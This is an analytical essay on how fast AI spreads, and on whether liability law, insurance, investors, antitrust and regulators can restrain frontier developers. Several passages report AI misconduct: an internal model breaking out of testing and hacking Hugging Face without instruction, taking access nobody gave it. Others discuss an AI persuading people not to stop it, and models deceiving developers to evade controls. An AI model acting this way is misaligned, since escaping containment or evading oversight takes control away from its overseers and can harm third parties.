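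Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a feature available, from diffusion, in which people change how they work. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Netflix or Facebook, but they reply that curious people will try anything with enough publicity, and that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel agrees that adoption has been ordinary. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) observes that most people take up a tool only once its usefulness is obvious, usually after watching an enthusiast use it.

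The critique responds that the PC is the wrong comparison, and that social media, search engines and smartphones took off within years. It also objects that surveys of adults miss AI that companies build into their own software, and probably miss the heaviest users. These are fair points about the speed of early growth, but they don't show how soon an ordinary office will be reorganised, which is what the electricity example is about.

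#### Use and revenue in 2026

Recent figures on everyday use favour the normal-technology view. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global workforce survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents.

Revenue is the best evidence for fast change. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, only about 0.1% of the world economy. But at the eightfold yearly growth that Todd calculated, their revenue would reach $6.4 trillion in two more years, more than 5% of today's world economy. Customers would hardly pay that much for tools they had not built deeply into their work. Revenue is therefore one of the better tests of the normal-technology view, which will be hard to defend unless growth slows sharply by mid-2028.

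#### Employment

National statistics still show little effect of AI. In May 2026, AI as Normal Technology cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that US unemployment was below 5% and that employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. This fits slow diffusion, but it would also fit the early months of a fast change, since companies often try a tool for a year or two before they cut staff.

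Call centres are a better place to look for an early effect, because chatbots can already do part of the job. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, finds that worldwide call-centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing. A general economic slowdown is therefore an unlikely explanation.

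The decline in these figures supports people who expect AI to replace workers, but it is slow, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A fall of 5.3% in about two and a half years is roughly 2% a year. At that rate, call-centre employment would take about 30 years to halve, though it would halve sooner if the decline sped up.

Some countries have gained jobs. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that Philippine employment in the industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million, while large US companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. Much of that growth may have come before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but AI may also be helping work to move abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of a barrier. A Filipino worker with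 an AI assistant could then replace an American worker, so counting only American job losses would overstate how much work AI was doing.

Most calls still involve people. In a report by Cresta, which sells AI to call centres, AI resolved 9% of customer conversations alone and worked with a human on 76% (cited in ETV Bharat, *'Press 1 For A Human'*, 2026). This is much closer to the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which people supervise AI and handle exceptions, than to full automation. It may be little comfort to workers who lose their jobs. Revelio Labs found that in middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who moved to new jobs reached better-paid technical or customer-success roles.

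These figures measure the spread of AI that can't yet do most jobs, so they are weaker evidence of how quickly employers would adopt AI that could.

### The diffusion gap

Scott Alexander's "diffusion gap" is the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. In Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 and accepted his median gap would expect AI to be doing half of knowledge work in 2038. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 and a three-year gap would expect this in 2048, but the change would be far more abrupt.

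His estimate starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He roughly halves that time because AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way.

The gap could be much shorter because AGI could do the work of adopting AGI. A company that bought PCs needed technicians, security experts, special software and training for its staff. An AGI could supply all of these and begin connecting itself to the company's systems the day after the contract was signed. In 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. AI agents taking over that work, along with much quicker installations, would be an early sign that Alexander's short gap was likely.

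Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century equipment, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Alexander agrees that regulation slows adoption considerably, and it accounts for almost all the probability he gives to gaps longer than ten years. But he notes that it delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years, and he expects AI's success in lightly regulated jobs to persuade regulators elsewhere. AGI would probably remove technical obstacles much faster than legal ones, so an advertising agency might change within a year or two of AGI's arrival, while a hospital might take a decade.

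Slow adoption in offices would not stop AI from improving. On Alexander's median estimates, AI that outperforms top geniuses in most fields would exist for six years before AI did half of office work. Society could look fairly normal during those years, while a few companies had systems far beyond anything most people had used.

### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

Many harms can happen only after organisations hand work to AI, so slow adoption gives people time to notice and correct problems. But a handful of people or a single company can cause other harms on their own.

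| Harm | What has to happen first | Does slow adoption by organisations delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Employers reorganise work around AI | Yes |
| Biased or faulty decisions about patients or borrowers | Hospitals and banks delegate the decisions | Yes |
| Governments and companies become too dependent on AI to withdraw it | They hand over essential work | Yes |
| Chatbots worsen a user's mental illness | An individual opens an app | Hardly |
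| A small group uses AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon | A few people get access to a capable model | No, and slow adoption of defences makes it worse |
| A developer loses control of a model | The developer builds and runs it | No |

A developer is the first organisation to use its newest model, often before outsiders know the model exists. It has strong reasons to give the model broad access to code and computers, because that access helps the model speed up research. Safety then depends on the company's internal controls, without the outside checks that a hospital or airline would impose. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how, in 2026, an internal OpenAI model that no customer had adopted broke out of testing and hacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. The damage was limited, but the episode contradicts the idea that AI gains power only when people grant it, because the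 model took access that nobody had given it.

Attackers can also move faster than the organisations they attack. A criminal group doesn't need approval from a procurement department or safety regulator, and it can use a tool that fails nine times in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to benefit from AI at least as much, because software makers can use it to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. But a fix protects a hospital only once it is installed, and the normal-technology view relies on organisations such as hospitals adopting technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that widely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so slow diffusion leaves a hospital exposed if it needs a year to update its systems.

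The timing of an AI takeover is harder to predict, because a takeover could happen with or without wide adoption. Alexander thinks it would probably take either superhuman AI that had spread widely or a far more powerful system that had spread less. If it depended on wide adoption, slow adoption would give people years in which they could still withdraw the AI. They would have much less time if an AI could persuade people not to stop it, which he thinks might become possible before wide adoption.

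The critique concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035. It mainly disagrees with them about how much safety slow adoption provides. Slow adoption protects well against harms that depend on adoption, such as job losses and bad automated decisions, but much less against what a developer's own model or a small group of attackers might do.

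## Can liability law, insurance and investors restrain AI developers?

Liability law can make AI developers more careful about injuries to people who can identify the company responsible and prove what it did. It is much weaker against a catastrophe, because no company can pay out more than it is worth. Insurance could raise that limit a little, but some insurers now exclude AI from their policies. Investors have mostly rewarded developers for moving fast, and rival developers who agreed to slow down might break competition law.

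### How the prospect of paying deters

In a negligence claim, an injured person must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this failure caused her injury, and that she suffered damage a court can compensate with money. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the failure and that it was a reasonably foreseeable result. A deliberate act by someone else, such as a crime, can break the chain of causation unless the defendant should have guarded against that act.

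In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose $2 million of extra testing would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion accident. The expected harm is $5 million, so skipping the tests is negligent. A company that expects to pay for the accident has the same reason to run the tests, even if no regulator requires them.

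Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product even if it took every reasonable care. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, a dangerous design or an inadequate warning. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The doctrine does not cover services, so AI companies have a strong reason to call a chatbot a service.

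### The chatbot death cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after a long attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, that October. She alleged that the company had no proper safeguards and that the app did not respond adequately when her son spoke of harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). She also sued Google, because the app's founders had worked there before starting the company and had since returned. Google maintained that Character.AI was a separate company (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*).

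In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the claims about defective design and missing warnings to go ahead. Lawyers disagree about whether she ruled that the chatbot was a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she did, because Garcia's complaint was about particular design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. That reading is safer, because at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The judge also declined to hold, at that point, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

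In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, on terms they did not disclose. No court decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicide with it. After he died in April 2025, his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and that the company put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that Raine misused the product and broke terms of service that forbid asking about self-harm. The company also says his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT.

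The family can answer the misuse argument more easily than the causation argument, because a teenager in distress is a foreseeable user of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. To decide causation, a jury would have to judge what a boy who was already suicidal would have done without ChatGPT.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge joined it with 11 other suits, over the Raines' opposition, and stayed them all until a coordinating judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). That October, 14 months after the Raines sued, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the same proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about elevenfold in 14 months, so a verdict on one model may arrive when far more capable ones are in use.

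#### Violence by users

Other plaintiffs want OpenAI to pay for crimes its users committed. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account for gun violence eight months earlier. The company closed the account but did not alert the police, and the attacker opened another. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that 30 people who were at the school sued in September, after seven families sued in April. They allege that executives concerned with public relations overruled a safety team that wanted to call the police. OpenAI denies this.

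OpenAI is also defending suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

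The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger argument on foreseeability, because OpenAI had looked at the account and judged it dangerous enough to close. But if courts hold companies liable only for what they noticed, a company can reduce its liability by monitoring less. Courts could avoid this by asking what a reasonable developer would have noticed, but they would then have to decide how closely a company should read its users' conversations.

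#### Suits by states

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Their main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe when they weren't. This can be easier to prove than a wrongful death, since a state can often win penalties for misleading consumers without showing that this killed anyone. The complaints also cite the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Iowa is therefore using an ordinary state lawsuit to address the danger that a developer will lose control of a model before releasing it.

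Cases against Meta over children's use of social media indicate how much such suits can cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million in March, and that a judge later added more than $500 million and ordered Meta to change its products for young users. Meta is appealing. The award is less than a tenth of 1% of the company's market value, which is more than $1 trillion. The order to change its products may matter more to Meta than the money.

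AI companies have already changed their products. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025. OpenAI added parental controls and stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with minors, though Thubron notes that it relaxed some other mental-health restrictions a month later. The lawsuits were not the only pressure on the companies, which were also getting very bad publicity while California was passing laws on chatbots. But the lawsuits made the facts public, and lawmakers cited those facts.

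### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or over the internet. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict and covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of personal data files. A maker also remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale if it still controls the product through updates.

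The directive's rules of evidence may help plaintiffs most. If European parents brought a plausible case like the Raines', the court could order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

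The directive leaves large gaps. Developers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed this defence. The defence could excuse many defects in AI systems, because developers can't fully explain how those systems work. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, discrimination, and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

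A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, such as a suit by a job applicant whom a company's hiring software had wrongly rejected. If the applicant proved that the company had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the software's decision. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims depend on each member state's national law.

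### Harm larger than the company

Suppose an AI developer is worth $500 billion and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But the company could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, so its expected payment is 1% of that, or $5 billion.

| Possible harm, at 1% probability | Expected harm | Most the company expects to pay | Share of harm it bears |
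|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion | 5% |

Now suppose a $10 billion safety programme would halve the risk. It would save society $50 billion in expectation but the company only $2.5 billion, so a company that considered only its own money would not fund it. Such a company would also gain nothing by reducing the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, because it would lose everything either way.

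The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Limited liability makes it worse, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. A rich company could also put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. Executives care about more than money and would suffer in a disaster too, but each would bear only a tiny part of the harm and could gain a great deal from winning the race.

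Character.AI shows how quickly a defendant's money can run out. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It hopes to settle all legal claims against it through the bankruptcy. Its largest announced deal is a $20 million licence to Disney. An award like the one against Meta in New Mexico would exceed its assets several times over. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing and staff, so it might have failed without any lawsuits. Garcia and the other families who settled in January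 had also sued Google. People who sue later may have to share what is left of Character.AI's assets with its other creditors.

### Harms that courts can't reach

The chatbot death cases have unusually good evidence, because the company holds a written record of the conversations. A victim of fraud may never learn which model wrote the message that fooled her. After a biological attack, investigators might find that the attacker had used several models, a search engine and a textbook, and would then have to show that one model made a difference. A developer would probably respond with the kind of argument about factual information that OpenAI made in Florida.

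If a disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. A developer can therefore expect to pay nothing for causing human extinction, however rich the company is and however strict the law. The same is true of a disaster that leaves people alive but destroys the institutions that could enforce a judgment.

Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run or alter it. A criminal can remove the safeguards and use the model on his own computer, where the developer can't see him or recall the copies. A court may then find that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation. Even if it holds the developer liable, the developer might be a university group with no money or a foreign company with no assets the court can seize. If widely available models are only a few months behind the best ones, as Narayanan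 and Kapoor estimate, heavy liability for the leading companies would delay this kind of misuse more than prevent it.

### Proposed repairs

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article by Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. Weil would allow these damages even without the malice or recklessness that courts normally require.

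In the example above, liability leaves $95 billion of expected harm uncovered. Suppose the same model also carries a 20% risk of a near miss, such as an escape that does $100 million of damage before engineers stop it. To charge the missing amount to that accident, a court would have to award

$95 billion ÷ 0.2 = $475 billion

in punitive damages, which a $500 billion company could just about pay. If the risk of a near miss were only 10%, the award would have to be $950 billion, and the company could not pay it. Weil's method therefore works only if smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes. A danger that arrived without warning would escape it.

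The arithmetic also assumes that a court can estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Irving and Huang would give a jury very different figures. American constitutional law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that they should seldom exceed nine times the compensation, and the award above is 4,750 times the compensation. The Court has also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Finally, the prospect of a $475 billion award for a near miss would give a company a very strong reason to hide near misses.

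A simpler proposal is to apply strict liability to advanced AI, as the law does to blasting with explosives, so that developers pay for the damage they cause however careful they were. Under negligence, a developer that follows the industry's best practice may owe nothing, even if that practice is poor. Strict liability would make it consider whether to build the model at all. Opponents object that this would punish careful developers along with careless ones and drive out small companies. It would also make developers pay for customers' misuse, unless the law made exceptions. Strict liability would make companies pay more often, but it would not raise the $500 billion ceiling.

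Compulsory insurance is meant to raise the limit on the damages a developer can pay. If a developer had to buy cover before training or releasing a model, the insurer would have its own money at stake and could inspect the company, charge more for risky practices or refuse to insure it. But the whole US property and casualty industry had a little over $1 trillion in capital at the end of 2024, so it could not insure a $10 trillion loss. A legal minimum of $10 billion, for example, would be realistic and would protect victims of ordinary accidents, but it would hardly change a developer's financial calculations about the worst ones.

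### Nuclear insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private companies would not build reactors because one accident could ruin them and insurers would not offer enough cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 solved the companies' problem by limiting their liability for an accident.

Today each US nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all US reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider further measures. In a serious accident the operator also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

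Critics call the limit a hidden subsidy, because nobody charges operators for the risk above $16 billion. A severe accident can cost far more. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion. Japan does not limit operators' liability, but the Fukushima plant's operator could not pay, and the state rescued it.

The shared layer gives operators a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and gives them grades that affect what operators pay for insurance. A similar pool for AI might require each of four rivals to contribute $100 billion if the developer in the example caused a disaster. The money available would rise from $500 billion to $900 billion, still only 9% of the harm. But each rival would expect to lose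 $1 billion from that developer's 1% risk of disaster, and would have good reason to demand safer practices. Nuclear operators found such cooperation fairly easy because most were regional monopolies, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard the methods an inspector would need to see.

#### What insurers cover now

Some insurers have moved to exclude AI from their policies, while others sell cover designed for it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors. By contrast, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began in 2025 to cover businesses for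 losses from faulty chatbots.

These policies mostly protect companies that use AI, and the sums insured are modest. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the paper's sources put the figure lower. Either amount is less than the New Mexico jury's award against Meta.

Insurers have two reasons to be cautious about covering AI. They set prices from records of past losses, and few exist for AI. They also rely on losses being mostly independent, so that premiums from the many customers without claims cover the few who have them. A fault in one popular model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. An insurer that excludes AI warns the businesses that buy its policies, but it also gives up the chance to demand better safety from them.

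### Investors, customers and auditors

A large pension fund ought to be a cautious investor in AI. If it has 2% of its money in AI developers and the rest spread across the economy, a $10 trillion disaster would cost it far more than one developer's success could earn it. A venture fund that has invested heavily in one company can lose only its stake, and may multiply it many times if the company succeeds. Such venture funds have had more influence over AI developers so far.

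The clearest test is OpenAI's own history, which suggests that a board with the formal power to restrain a company may be unable to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a legal duty to the public and none to investors, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Investors and nearly all the staff, many of whom held valuable stakes, pressed for his return, and he returned within five days. The board had not accused him of a particular safety failure, so the episode doesn't prove that investors would overrule a clear safety decision.

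Stock market listings could give investors slightly more power to restrain AI developers, because listed companies must disclose serious risks and shareholders can sue if they are misled. Anthropic has already stated in its listing filing that its pace of research has passed an important safety threshold. But disclosure helps only if investors want companies to slow down. With frontier companies' revenue growing at a rate of eightfold a year, most shareholders would probably want them to buy more chips instead.

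Customers punish failures that hurt them. A bank will leave a developer whose model leaks the bank's data, and it can demand inspections and compensation in the contract. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would mostly fall on others.

Auditors rely on the companies they examine to give them access, and usually to pay them. Even METR, which takes no fees, had to accept Anthropic's redactions. Companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors, who could do better if a bad report had consequences, such as a higher insurance premium or a delayed release.

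Companies sometimes slow down under pressure. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning and its work on a new model, Astra, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had a newer generation of models by November. In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement asking for government help with "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", a problem that their managers, investors and customers had not solved.

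### Why competition law may block a slowdown

An agreement seems the obvious solution if each developer would slow down as long as its rivals did too. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its progress, and the heads of three rivals publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

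The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes a paid subscription worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down alone. Their lead lawyer says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements control its safety. In November the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

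The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms to it. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could see an agreement between AI developers to slow down as a limit on output. A promise to fund safety research together, while each company sets its own timetable, would carry much less legal risk.

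Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held, in effect, that Congress had chosen competition and that an industry can't set it aside because it thinks competition is unsafe. The argument for an agreed slowdown in AI development is almost the same as the engineers'. AI developers might distinguish their case by showing that they fear a danger to the public at large and wouldn't gain higher prices, but slowing down would also cut their costs.

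The subscribers must still prove both an agreement and a loss. Public statements of support for an idea may not amount to an agreement, and companies that merely act alike are not breaking the law. As for the loss, METR found that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a harmful slowdown. But the award could be large, because American law triples the damages. If ten million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million.

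#### Exemptions and guidance

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies could start without one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

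Antitrust officials were unsympathetic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement assuring companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. By analogy, developers could probably exchange reports of incidents and flaws in their models. Release dates, spending on training and the pace of progress are much closer to what competition law protects.

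Most of the antitrust experts on a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One said industries had long used safety as a cover for rules against competitors. Another thought it was not the agencies' role to trade competition against safety at all. Guidance would help companies that want to share safety research, because the Justice Department can state in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. Such a statement doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, though a court may find it persuasive.

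Competition law allows companies to lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, and obeying such a law is not conspiracy. A legal limit would also bind developers who refused to join a voluntary pact. One expert on the Chamber's panel preferred that government regulate AI before harm occurs, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent the risks themselves.

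## Can existing regulators reach these risks, and what do new rules add?

Existing regulators can act once somebody sells an AI system, treats patients with it, puts it on the road or sends it abroad. They have little power over a model that only its developer uses. Newer laws in California and the European Union require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and New York's will do the same from January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

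### Powers that predate frontier AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has already applied these tests to AI. In 2024, DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, and a model still in the laboratory has no consumers who could be injured. The FTC could act on such a model only if the developer had told the public something false about it.

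The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Riskier devices need clearance or approval before sale, which makes this the strictest of the older systems. Because coverage depends on the maker's intention, a program sold to detect tumours needs clearance, but a general chatbot usually doesn't, even if millions of people ask it medical questions.

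Carmakers certify their own vehicles, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can demand a recall when it finds a safety defect. After the agency investigated Tesla's Autopilot, the company recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and changed their software remotely. Financial regulators can ask a bank to show that it tests the models it relies on. The Securities and Exchange Commission polices what companies tell investors, so it can act against a developer with listed shares that makes false statements about its unreleased models.

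Export control has come closest to governing what happens inside a developer. The Commerce Department can restrict software as well as goods, and it can treat giving a foreigner in California access to controlled technology as an export. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company responded by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said officials had given details only verbally, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Commerce then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on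 Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* says the order went beyond the usual controls on physical goods. Washington had restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, but taking a product away from American customers this way was unusual. Even so, the order did not stop Anthropic's American researchers from using the models to build better ones.

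The government has used an older law to get information about unreleased models. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Power | What triggers it | Can it reach a model used only inside its developer? |
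|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | A company misleads or injures consumers | Only through false public statements |
| Medical devices | The maker intends a medical use | No |
| Vehicle safety | A vehicle has a safety defect | No |
| Finance | A bank relies on a model, or a company misleads investors | Only through false statements to investors |
| Export control | Controlled technology goes abroad or to a foreign national | Partly, by barring foreign staff |
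| Defense Production Act | The president invokes it for national defence | Yes, but Biden used it only to obtain information |

Trump's claim that the government already has tremendous regulatory power over AI companies is therefore much stronger for products than for unreleased models.

### Laws written for frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

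The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

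SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must address these models, and the developer must send summaries of their risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, but they give state officials more information than most older laws do.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls counts if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the duty to report a similar attack would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived their developer.

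New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. New York's law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

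The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The European Commission can also designate models below that level. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of all general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones.

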